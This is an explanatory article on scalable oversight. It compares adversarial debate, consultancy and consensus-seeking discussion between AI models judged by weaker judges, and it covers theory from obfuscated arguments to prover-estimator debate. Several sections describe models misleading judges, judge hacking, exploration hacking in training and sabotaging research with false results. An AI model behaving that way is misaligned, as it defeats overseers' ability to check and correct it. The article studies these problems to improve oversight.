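# Settling disagreements between AI models: adversarial debate compared with collaborative deliberation

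## When models disagree and the judge knows less than they do

AI models often give conflicting answers to the same question, and a judge (a person or a model) must read what they say and decide which answer is right. This is hard when the judge knows less about the subject than the models do. To help the judge, researchers have proposed having the models argue against each other, examine the question together, or answer separately and vote. The problem belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor can reliably supervise a stronger AI system. Interest in it comes mainly from AI safety, where researchers worry that people will keep rating the work of AI systems whose mistakes they can no longer see.

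A dispute over a programming-contest problem in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows the difficulty. The problem, "Blocked Points", starts with a grid of points at whole-number coordinates and a circle of radius n around the origin. The task is to find the smallest number of points to block so that no path of single steps (up, down, left or right) joins an unblocked point in the circle to an unblocked point outside it. The problem statement gives the answers 4, 8 and 16 for n = 1, 2 and 3. A model called gpt-oss-120B wrote a program that rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies by four, which gives 16 for n = 3. The same model, in the separate role of critic, declared the program wrong, claiming that it multiplies n itself by four and so prints 12 for n = 3.

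That objection is false. The program prints 16 for n = 3, and the judge, a smaller model called gpt-oss-20B, confirmed this by tracing the code. It then ruled the program correct with 99% confidence. But the program is wrong, because at n = 4 it prints 16 and the right answer is 20. (One can match twenty points in the circle with twenty different neighbours outside it, and every such pair needs at least one blocked point.) The critic was right that the program was wrong but gave a bad argument for it, which the proposer correctly rebutted. A judge that could not have written the program is poorly equipped to sort this out.

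### What the judge can do

In direct answering, the judge answers without consulting the models. This serves mostly as a comparison condition, to test whether reading the models' exchange improves the judge's answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran it as a separate condition in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead asked each judge for an answer and a confidence score before and after the debate, so each judge's first response served as their own baseline.

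The judge can also hear from just one model. In this setup, called consultancy, the model argues for an answer and the judge may question it, but no opponent replies. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their consultant had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, and got double the space per turn so that a round of consultancy could hold as much argument as a round of debate. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common training method in which people's ratings of a model's output become its reward. If the raters cannot tell true from false, RLHF trains models to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as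 the judge in consultancy.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, usually over a few rounds, and the judge reads the transcript and picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than truths when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw. The models may write each round at the same time or take turns, in which case the second can answer the argument the first has just made. In a related format, used in "Blocked Points", a proposer offers an answer, a critic assesses or attacks it, and the judge rules on that one answer.

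The judge can also let the models confer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with two models that have given different answers. At each turn, the models look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange stops when they agree or run out of turns, and the judge checks the result.

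Finally, the models can answer separately, without discussion, and the most common answer wins. Two models that disagree would tie, so a vote needs more models or several attempts from the same model.

### To win, to agree or to inform

What the speakers are trying to do matters more than who speaks and in what order. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three incentives in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* and define each as a quantity for the model to maximise.

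In adversarial debate, a model's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its side. The game is zero-sum: one player's gain is the other's loss. Michael and colleagues scored their human debaters this way, by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally put on their answer. If the judge ends at 80% to 20%, one debater scores about −0.32 and the other about −2.32. Nothing in the formula mentions which answer is true. The truth matters to the debaters only insofar as it matters to the judge, so a debater stuck with the false answer does best by misleading. (The judge had a different incentive. It was the same logarithm for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, which favours honest probabilities and short debates.)

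In consensus-seeking discussion, each model's reward is the probability that the two end up with the same answer, so neither has a reason to deceive anyone. But a model with a correct objection that the other doesn't share can increase its reward by dropping the objection, and the judge may never hear of it.

In collaborative exchange, a model is rewarded for the information its message adds about the right answer, beyond what the judge already has. It can therefore do well by conceding a correct point, and also by refusing to concede when the other side is wrong. A judge's verdict and agreement are both easy to score, but nobody can measure how much a message reveals about an answer that nobody knows. In practice, this incentive is usually a prompt instruction to bring out missing evidence, check the other side's claims and admit what is right, and the model may not follow it.

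The names used in the literature are a poor guide to these distinctions. Researchers have used "debate" for contests before a judge and also for round-robin discussions that end in a vote. The proposer-and-critic format can go with any of the three incentives. In "Blocked Points", Elasky and colleagues told their models that this was a collaborative review in which both could win or both could lose, and the critic lost if it rejected a program that the judge found correct. The exchange was therefore not zero-sum, however combative the speeches were. In what follows, "adversarial debate" refers only to exchanges in which each model is rewarded for winning the judge over or instructed to do so.

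### Choices that change the result

Two experiments on "debate" can differ in several other ways, and conflicting results often come from these.

One design choice is whether to assign the models sides or let them choose. Assigned sides let researchers see what happens when a capable model argues for something false, which current models seldom choose to do. But they also make the comparison between debate and consultancy an odd one. A consultant with an assigned side argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a finding that debate beats consultancy means only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) make this criticism in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, and Kenton and colleagues themselves call consultancy a weak baseline. Under open choice, the consultant argues for whichever answer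 it prefers. In the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, one debater picks a side and the other has to oppose it. Elasky and colleagues also let the critic agree.

Michael and colleagues created an information gap by using questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Because the stories are invented, the judge can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge, but a debater can help simply by quoting the right passage. In "Blocked Points", the judge had the whole problem and the whole program but lacked the skill to find the error. Jiang and colleagues consider the information gap a poor substitute for a gap in ability, and the two do seem to call for different kinds of help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried something in between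 by giving a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge.

Experiments also differ in how strong the judge is. If the judge is the same model as the debaters, the experiment shows whether a model can improve its own answers by arguing with itself, but it provides little evidence about oversight. When the judge is weaker, the size of the gap varies widely. On the contest problems, gpt-oss-120B solves 68% by itself and its judge, gpt-oss-20B, solves 59%. In another of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, the debater (Gemini 3.1 Pro) solves 62.5% and the judge (Gemini 3 Flash) only 12.5%. Researchers have no comparable figure for human judges and instead look for questions outside the judges' expertise. Carro and colleagues wrote questions about little-known scientific and technological developments.

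The last choice is how to use the verdict. At answer time, a verdict determines whether to accept one answer, so a mistake affects only that answer. As a training reward, it changes how the model behaves afterwards, so the model learns from the judge's mistakes too. Over many rounds, a model can learn judge hacking, which is winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind debate gives guarantees only for debaters trained to convergence on the judge's verdicts, whereas their own experiments, like most, prompt existing models to debate. Such experiments are a sensible first check, but they are weak evidence for or against using debate in training.

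### What counts as success

The obvious measure is judge accuracy, the share of the judge's decisions that match the known correct answer. Accuracy works well when there are two answers that are equally likely to be correct, so that guessing scores 50%, but it works badly when the judge rules on a proposer that is usually right.

If a proposer gives 1,000 answers and 608 are right, a judge who agrees with everything has an accuracy of 60.8% without evaluating any of them. The problem shows up in the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as right. Here it is 100%, because the judge accepts all 392 wrong answers.

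Macro-F1 combines the judge's performance on right and wrong answers into one number. For each class, precision P is the share of the judge's labels in that class that are correct, and recall R is the share of the class that the judge finds. The F1 score for the class is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. For the judge who always agrees, the right answers have P = 0.608 and R = 1, so their F1 is 0.756. The wrong answers have an F1 of 0 because the judge never catches one, so the macro-F1 is 0.378.

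Suppose another judge accepts 370 of the 608 right answers and rejects 238 of the 392 wrong ones. This judge also makes 608 correct decisions, so accuracy is again 60.8%, but the false positive rate falls to 39% and macro-F1 rises to 0.60. If the goal is only to get as many correct verdicts as possible, the two judges are equally good. For training, Elasky and colleagues argue that false positives are the worse error, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrongly rejecting an answer only withholds a reward.

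A gain in macro-F1 can come partly from a change in how often the judge says "right". If half the answers are right, a judge who flips a coin scores 0.50, and a judge who says "right" at random nine times out of ten scores about 0.40, though neither knows anything. It is therefore best to look at both error rates alongside macro-F1.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to judge accuracy as a measure for a more basic reason. A protocol in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it would get excellent accuracy while models are mostly truthful, yet it is equivalent to having no oversight. They propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The measure is the logarithm of the judge's belief in the model when it argues for the truth, minus the logarithm of that belief when it argues for a falsehood. If the judge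 believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, it is zero. This measure is closer to what matters in training, though it relies on today's models imitating a liar convincingly when asked.

### What a disagreement tells the judge

When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, and a judge can tell this without knowing the subject. Chen and colleagues locate the useful information in these disagreements. Suppose two models each get 20 questions wrong out of 100. If they miss the same 20, they never disagree, and comparing their answers doesn't help the judge. If they share only 5 mistakes, they disagree on 30 questions, and a judge who settled all 30 correctly would be left with 5 errors instead of 20.

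Those 5 are shared errors, meaning that several models give the same wrong answer, so no disagreement reveals them. Agreement after a discussion is no more reliable. Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when one model starts a discussion with the right answer and both end with a wrong one.

Debaters can share an error even while they disagree. In its last speech on "Blocked Points", the critic still called the program wrong, but it endorsed the proposer's formula, four times n rounded up to a power of two, as correct. The formula fits all three samples in the problem statement but fails for n = 10, where blocking 56 points is enough. The judge accepted the formula too and listed 64 as the expected output for that case.

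## The case for adversarial debate

A judge who cannot check an answer may still be able to check an objection to it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a training method in *AI safety via debate*. People can teach a model some tasks by demonstrating them. They can also rate its attempts at tasks they cannot do themselves, such as making a robot do a backflip. On harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice, so a second model has to point it out. The objection may be wrong, so the first model needs a chance to reply, and the two keep arguing until the dispute comes down to something the judge can decide.

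### The game

In the basic version, the models first state their answers, which may be the same, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The game is zero-sum. Both sides can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as the program AlphaZero learned Go. The debates train the model, so afterwards users can take its opening answer without running a debate.

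The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which could hold for some judges and questions but not others. If it holds, they hope that both models will tell the truth at equilibrium. At equilibrium, neither model can improve its chances of winning by changing only its own strategy. The models choose their own sides, so the rules don't force either to lie.

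Training a model to be convincing could teach it to deceive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models whenever both are honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty that a training process could score, and two models with a shared reward could settle on lies that support each other. A zero-sum game discourages this because each model gains by exposing the other's lies.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, and nothing about other considerations such as beaches or temperatures. Because each model made the strongest reply it could find, the outcome is also evidence about the arguments they left out. If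 the first model switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, it loses because it has abandoned its original answer. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk.

Language models in 2018 could not hold such a debate, so the first test used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. An honest program argued for the true digit, and a dishonest one argued for a false digit. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. With pixels chosen through debate, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images, where winning meant beating all nine possible false answers. That figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to commit to one false digit at the start, which is a good reason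 to make debaters state their answers first. The test favored the honest program in one respect, because debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them.

### What a limited judge can decide

To study what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with H, a computer program that runs in polynomial time. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. They then examined which questions H can settle as it gets more help.

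Without help, H can settle the questions that a polynomial-time program can answer, which form the class P. If one model may supply a solution x for H to check, H can settle any question of the form "is there an x that H accepts?" These questions form the class NP, which includes many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. If a second model may attack the solution with a reply y, the question becomes "is there an x that H accepts whatever y the opponent gives?" Each further round adds another "is there" or "whatever" to the question. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Examples include who wins a Go position under a limit on the number of moves, and the state of a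 deterministic simulation after exponentially many steps.

Their theorem states that for every question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom the correct side wins if both sides play perfectly. The proof is short because it relies on a textbook result that any PSPACE question can be rewritten in the form "is there a first move such that, whatever the reply, there is a next move such that ... H accepts?" This is the same as asking whether the first player has a winning strategy. The judge only has to run H once, on the moves the players chose. With two options per turn and 100 turns, the judge reads only one of about 10^30 possible debates.

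The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect trained models to settle everything in PSPACE. They take it to suggest that debate could settle questions the judge could not settle alone.

### Finding one wrong invoice in 1,024

Suppose two models disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices. The proposer says they add up to $250,900, and the critic says this is wrong. The judge can read an invoice and add two numbers but doesn't have time to go through all the invoices.

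The proposer has to split its total in two, and claims $120,000 for invoices 1 to 512 and $130,900 for invoices 513 to 1,024. The judge checks that these add up to $250,900. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two sums must be wrong, and the critic names the one it disputes, here the second. The proposer splits that sum into two sums of 256 invoices each, the critic names one of those, and so on. Each round halves the disputed range, so after ten rounds only invoice 700 is left, which the proposer has had to claim is for $1,000. The judge looks at invoice 700, sees that it is for $100, and rules for the critic.

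A proposer with the right total gives the true sum at every split, so the final claimed amount matches the invoice whichever halves the critic picks. If the total is wrong, the proposer can choose which half contains the error at each split but cannot remove it, because two correct sums cannot add up to an incorrect total. The judge does ten additions and reads one invoice. Doubling the number of invoices would add only one round. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below a large number, with a judge who tests a single number at the end.

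*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge has to read. In one of its protocols, the proposer writes down the result of every step of a computation, the critic points to one step, and the judge reads only the critic's pointer and the three entries that bear on that step. For a computation of s elementary operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 operations. The paper also proves that any judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input. The judge's reading time is therefore unlikely to stop debate from working, but these results, like the 2018 theorem, assume all-powerful debaters.

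### When nobody can find the error

The critic in the invoice debate had a demanding task, because it needed the true sum of each half to name the right half each time.

Now suppose the proposer works from a ledger into which a clerk copied all 1,024 amounts, getting one wrong. Both models know, by a shortcut the judge cannot follow, that the ledger's total is $900 too high. Neither knows which entry is wrong. To find out, they would have to check the entries against the invoices one by one, and neither has the resources to do that.

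The proposer can still defend the total. It reads the sum of each half off the ledger, and the sums always add up. The critic has to guess which half contains the error. It has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing correctly in each round, and so a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing correctly in all ten rounds. The judge almost always checks an invoice that matches the ledger and accepts a total that both models can identify as wrong.

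This is an obfuscated argument, a problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 after running debates between people on physics questions. The side with the wrong answer could often build such an argument. Distrusting every long argument doesn't solve the problem, because the judge would see the same evidence if the ledger were correct. The sums would add up, the invoice would match, and the critic would insist that there was an error somewhere.

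*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. Two models debate whether a huge number is prime. A quick test shows both that it is not, but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest proposer argues that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into intervals and claiming that none of the intervals contains one. To identify the false claim, the critic would have to find a factor, which it cannot do if the number is large enough. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Models with realistic limits may find it harder to refute a false argument than to make one.

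### Writing the whole argument out

One solution is to require arguments with no gaps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest model needs little more computation to win than to solve the problem. If solving it takes T steps, winning takes on the order of T log T, even against a dishonest model with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with T. The protocols also allow for a judge who gives different answers to the same question on different days. The honest model is then only more likely than not to win a single debate, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result can bring its chance of winning as close to certain as desired.

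Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) explain in the conference version of the paper why it matters that the honest model's computation is limited. If a theorem allows unlimited computation, the honest model may have to win by searching through every possible solution, which no real model can do.

To prevent obfuscation, the proposer must write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. In the invoice case, it hands over the whole ledger, and the critic compares all 1,024 entries with the invoices, so it knows which entry to name. The judge again reads one invoice. The paper's own example is a model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. No company could pay experts to read every draft the model produces in training, but a judge could rule on a small, fixed number of sentences from each.

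The drawback is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that a model's own computation may be short while the version a person could judge is too long for any model to produce. Similarly, a programmer who had to document every line thoroughly enough to answer any question a reviewer could raise would finish few programs. The 2018 debates were attractive because they explored only one path through an argument, so nobody had to write out the whole argument.

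The 2023 paper also gives a theoretical reason for having an opponent. According to a classic theorem, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any question in PSPACE. But the proof needs an exact mathematical definition of the problem, and human judgement has no such definition. A protocol can ask a person a question but cannot inspect how they reached their answer, so theorists treat the person as a black box. The single-prover theorem fails when the computation includes a black box, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues restore efficient checking by adding a competing prover.

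However, a competing prover is not always needed. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) in which one prover is enough, for example when the computation still gives the right answer if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to short debates along a single path and changed the critic's task. The critic now only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be right, rather than find the error, so they call it the estimator. They call the proposer the prover.

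In each round, the prover breaks the current claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether its probability is too high or too low. When the prover breaks that subclaim down, the estimator's probabilities for the parts imply a new probability for the subclaim. The prover gains the difference between the old and new probabilities if the change is in the direction it named, and loses the difference if not. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the new probability.

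The estimator's probabilities reflect the fact that exactly one entry in the faulty ledger is wrong. It gives each half a 1 in 2 chance of containing the error, each quarter 1 in 4, and each invoice 1 in 1,024. These probabilities are consistent from round to round, so on average the prover gains nothing along the way. At the last invoice, the prover can bet that the estimate of 1,023/1,024 for "this entry is right" is too low. It gains 1/1,024 with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 with probability 1/1,024, so its average gain is zero. The opposite bet does no better. To make a profit, the prover would have to locate the error. The prover also misses the small opening reward for agreeing with the estimator about the main claim, because the estimator gives the total no chance of being right.

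Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy of a dishonest prover, there is an estimator that uses not much more computation and whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, tell from the truth.

The protocol must also let an honest prover win. If the estimator wrongly doubts a true claim, it must contradict either itself in a later round or the human judgement at the end. The stakes rise each round, so catching the estimator once outweighs all the prover's earlier losses. But suppose a conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true. A dishonest estimator can put each at 99% and insist that exactly one is false. It has then denied the conclusion while being off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, so the prover gains almost nothing by challenging any of them.

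To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume stability, which means that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. A step of the argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being flipped from its true value. For example, suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies, which is a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. This gives ρ = 4, however many studies there are. The sum of the invoices is much more fragile, because one wrong entry makes the total wrong.

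If the prover knows the answers to its subclaims and can find a stable way of breaking the problem down, it answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at equilibrium, where ε is a tolerance that sets how reliably those two conditions must hold. If it can find only unstable arguments, it loses even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example because every step has to hold, and for those they suggest proofs that a computer can check.

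The first preprint defined stability as a condition on conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found it, and the July 2026 revision applies the condition to the probability of each subclaim by itself.

The corrected theorem is still limited in three ways. First, its guarantee holds on average over questions, so a dishonest prover may win on some of them. Second, it holds for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then plays the best response to it. Third, the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs the estimator needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find the estimator some other way. Researchers have since tried to train debaters in this format.

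### Checking at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proposer breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic may object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If it is, the proposer loses at once. If not, the critic picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one until it reaches something the judge can check.

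Suppose a dispute is over whether a manager approved most of 1,024 invoices, and the proposer claims approval for 683 of them, about two-thirds. If a manager did not approve most of the invoices, at most 512 were approved, so at least 171 of the proposer's 683 statements are false. A critic that picks one of the 683 at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a false one. After 20 such debates, the chance that the critic has never found one is at most about 0.3%. The critic can do this without identifying the missing approvals in advance. But if the proposer had claimed just 513 approvals, a single false one would overturn the majority, and the critic could reject the argument as too sensitive.

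For other kinds of argument, the critic gives each subclaim a weight. Any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and the critic makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This minimum total is the sensitivity ρ, which Li and colleagues show to be equivalent to the stability measure of 2025. The critic then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the proposer's false subclaims form one of the sets that overturn it. They therefore have a total weight of at least 1 out of at most ρ, so the critic picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. After d rounds, the chance of catching the proposer is at least 1/ρ^d, and repeating the debate raises it.

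The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate in two ways. It covers every individual question, not just the average, and following the protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for both models, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other model does.

Li and colleagues also prove that nobody can do much better as long as human judgement stays a black box. When the question is the exact total of the invoices, each split into halves has ρ = 2, so ten rounds give ρ^d = 1,024. Their lower bound implies that, to be right 90% of the time, the critic and the judge would together have to check at least 819 of the 1,024 invoices if they have no other way to learn about the entries, which is hardly better than checking them all.

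The 2026 protocol offers the best current guarantee for models with realistic limits, but it makes no use of the critic's expertise. In the 2018 game, the critic won by using knowledge that the judge lacked. In the 2026 protocol, the critic measures how fragile an argument is and then takes a random sample, which an ordinary program could do. Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap and ask whether another protocol could use the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer.

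### What counts as a correct answer

All these theorems assume that the judge makes no systematic errors. In the 2018 theorem, the judge is a program that never errs. In the later ones, it is a black box whose answers to the final, simple questions define what is true, though it may be slow and, in the 2023 protocols, noisy. A "correct" answer is therefore the one that people would reach if they examined the complete argument with great care. If everyone who judges invoices misreads the same foreign date format, that misreading counts as the truth under these theorems.

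Errors that a debater can predict and steer towards are more harmful than errors with no consistent direction, which tend to average out over many training debates.

### What else has to hold for safety

Even a perfect protocol would not show that a model trained with it is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, in this case an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman model for its own AI research. The model works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues focus mainly on the threat that the model sabotages the research with false results.

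First, training must have brought the model close to the best strategy in the debate game. Buhl and colleagues think the main obstacle is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument, so that people don't learn about it. They list several ideas for detecting this but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

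The best strategy must then also be truthful. To support this, the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to defeat obfuscated arguments, on stability, and on judges without large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that follows up every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. Debate approximates this process with fewer resources, so it has the same faults. A term may have different meanings in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim will not notice. Some knowledge, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running, may come from long experience and be impossible to convey in a chain of steps.

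The model must also stay honest after its initial training. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the debates and training while the model is in use, so that if it starts to cheat, it soon loses reward for doing so.

Finally, the model must be used in a setting where the remaining errors would not cause serious harm. If a model takes 2,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, the company should expect about two bad actions, and it has to show that a handful could not do serious damage even if they were the worst ones possible. As an extra check, it would hold several debates about the finished paper and use the paper only if it passed them all. This approach does not work where one bad action could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

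### What the theory leaves to experiment

No theorem can show whether real judges are accurate enough. Irving and colleagues suspected that debate could fail if the judge's skill is below some threshold, and that above it only the models' abilities would limit what debate can do. They did not know whether people meet that threshold. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a critic may need premises that both models accept but the judge does not.

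Irving and colleagues imagine a long technical debate about a proof of several thousand pages, which ends in a single inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never heard of either could still check that the conclusion follows from the premises. They expect this to make readers uneasy, and they leave open whether a debater could hide a flaw from such a judge. They propose a simple test in which the judge gives an opinion after every statement. If the judge is still switching sides during the last few statements, the debate has not settled anything.

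The other open question is whether training reaches the equilibrium that the theorems describe. Self-play has worked very well for Go and chess, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that it works for every game. They describe a possible cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest and, because neither meets any lies, forget how to refute them. Then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes breaks such cycles. A losing model may also try a misleading argument, because a win-or-lose verdict makes a heavy loss no worse than a narrow one. Some researchers argue that competition can even lead debaters to send the judge uninformative messages. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to train for than a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they have not trained any models to test this.

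## The case for collaborative exchange

A debater who has to win has a reason to mislead whenever the opponent is right. Models that collaborate don't have that reason, and each can use what the other knows. Researchers first tried the simplest version, in which models talk until they agree, without a judge.

### Talking until the answers match

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of a language model answer the same question separately. They then gave each copy the others' answers as additional information and prompted it for an updated answer, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. The prompt gave no copy a side to defend, which makes the method a consensus-seeking discussion despite the word "debate" in the title.

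In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy calculated a total of 225 gems and the other 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy correctly calculated that there were 140 rubies but got the emeralds wrong and answered 560. A round later it changed its answer to 595, which is correct.

Three copies of GPT-3.5 solved 81.8% of a set of arithmetic problems after two rounds of discussion, compared with 67.0% for one copy and 69.0% for a majority vote of three. On 100 grade-school word problems the figures were 85%, 77% and 81%, but the four-point lead over the vote is within sampling error. Discussion also used more computation, since three copies write at least six answers over two rounds, compared with three for the vote. Choi, Zhu and Li later found in *Debate or Vote* (2025) that voting alone accounts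 for most of the gains researchers had credited to discussion.

Discussion can reach an answer that none of the models started with, which a vote cannot do. In another problem, Carla downloads a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer spends 20 minutes on an update, and she has to restart the download from the beginning. ChatGPT first calculated a total time of 120 minutes, and Google's Bard calculated 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT changed its answer to 160 minutes, which is correct.

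Du and colleagues also noticed that the models were "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human ratings. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers. Groups nearly always converged on one answer. Sometimes that answer was wrong, and each model confidently stated that it was correct and that the others agreed.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) later reported in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that models often switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading another model's reasoning, and that accuracy can fall over the rounds even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy also fell, from 49% to 44%, when panels of AI judges had to reach a consensus after a debate. The loss came from panels that had started out mostly right, whose accuracy dropped from 93% to 82%. Accuracy stayed about the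 same when panels deliberated without having to agree.

### Two ways to lose information

Chen and colleagues argue that competing to win and trying to agree both cost the judge information. In their setup, two models disagree about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a piece of text contains an error. The judge knows each model's first answer and its reasons, and then reads what they write to each other. Each message multiplies the judge's odds by some factor. With logarithms, the factors add up:

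Λ = Λ₀ + l_A + l_B

Here Λ₀ is the judge's log odds before the exchange, and l_A and l_B are the logarithms of the factors that the two models' messages contribute.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Model A has evidence that favours "error" 4 to 1, and model B has independent evidence that favours "no error" 3 to 2. A judge who sees both multiplies 4/1 by 2/3 and gets 8 to 3, so the probability of an error is 8/11, or about 73%.

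In adversarial debate, B has no reason to admit that its evidence is only 3 to 2. If B claims 9 to 1 and the judge believes it, the odds become 4 to 9 and the judge puts the probability of an error at 31%. If A also exaggerates to 9 to 1, the two claims cancel out and the judge is back at 50%.

A judge who expects this does best to ignore both speakers. Once the judge ignores them, neither gains by saying anything more useful. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, because the messages carry no information about the answer. It comes from the theory of cheap talk, which Crawford and Sobel founded in 1982 to study messages that bring the sender no direct reward or penalty.

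Chen and colleagues prove that at the worst equilibrium of adversarial debate, the judge errs exactly as often as without the transcript. The judge can always ignore the transcript, so the error rate cannot be higher. It also cannot be lower, because however the judge decides, there is an equilibrium in which the debaters' messages don't depend on the right answer.

For consensus-seeking discussion, Chen and colleagues use a filter that shows the judge only what both models accept. In the example, neither model accepts the other's evidence, so the judge sees nothing and stays at 50%. Discarding part of a message cannot add to what it reveals, by a standard theorem of information theory. The judge is worse off whenever the discarded disagreement would have changed the verdict.

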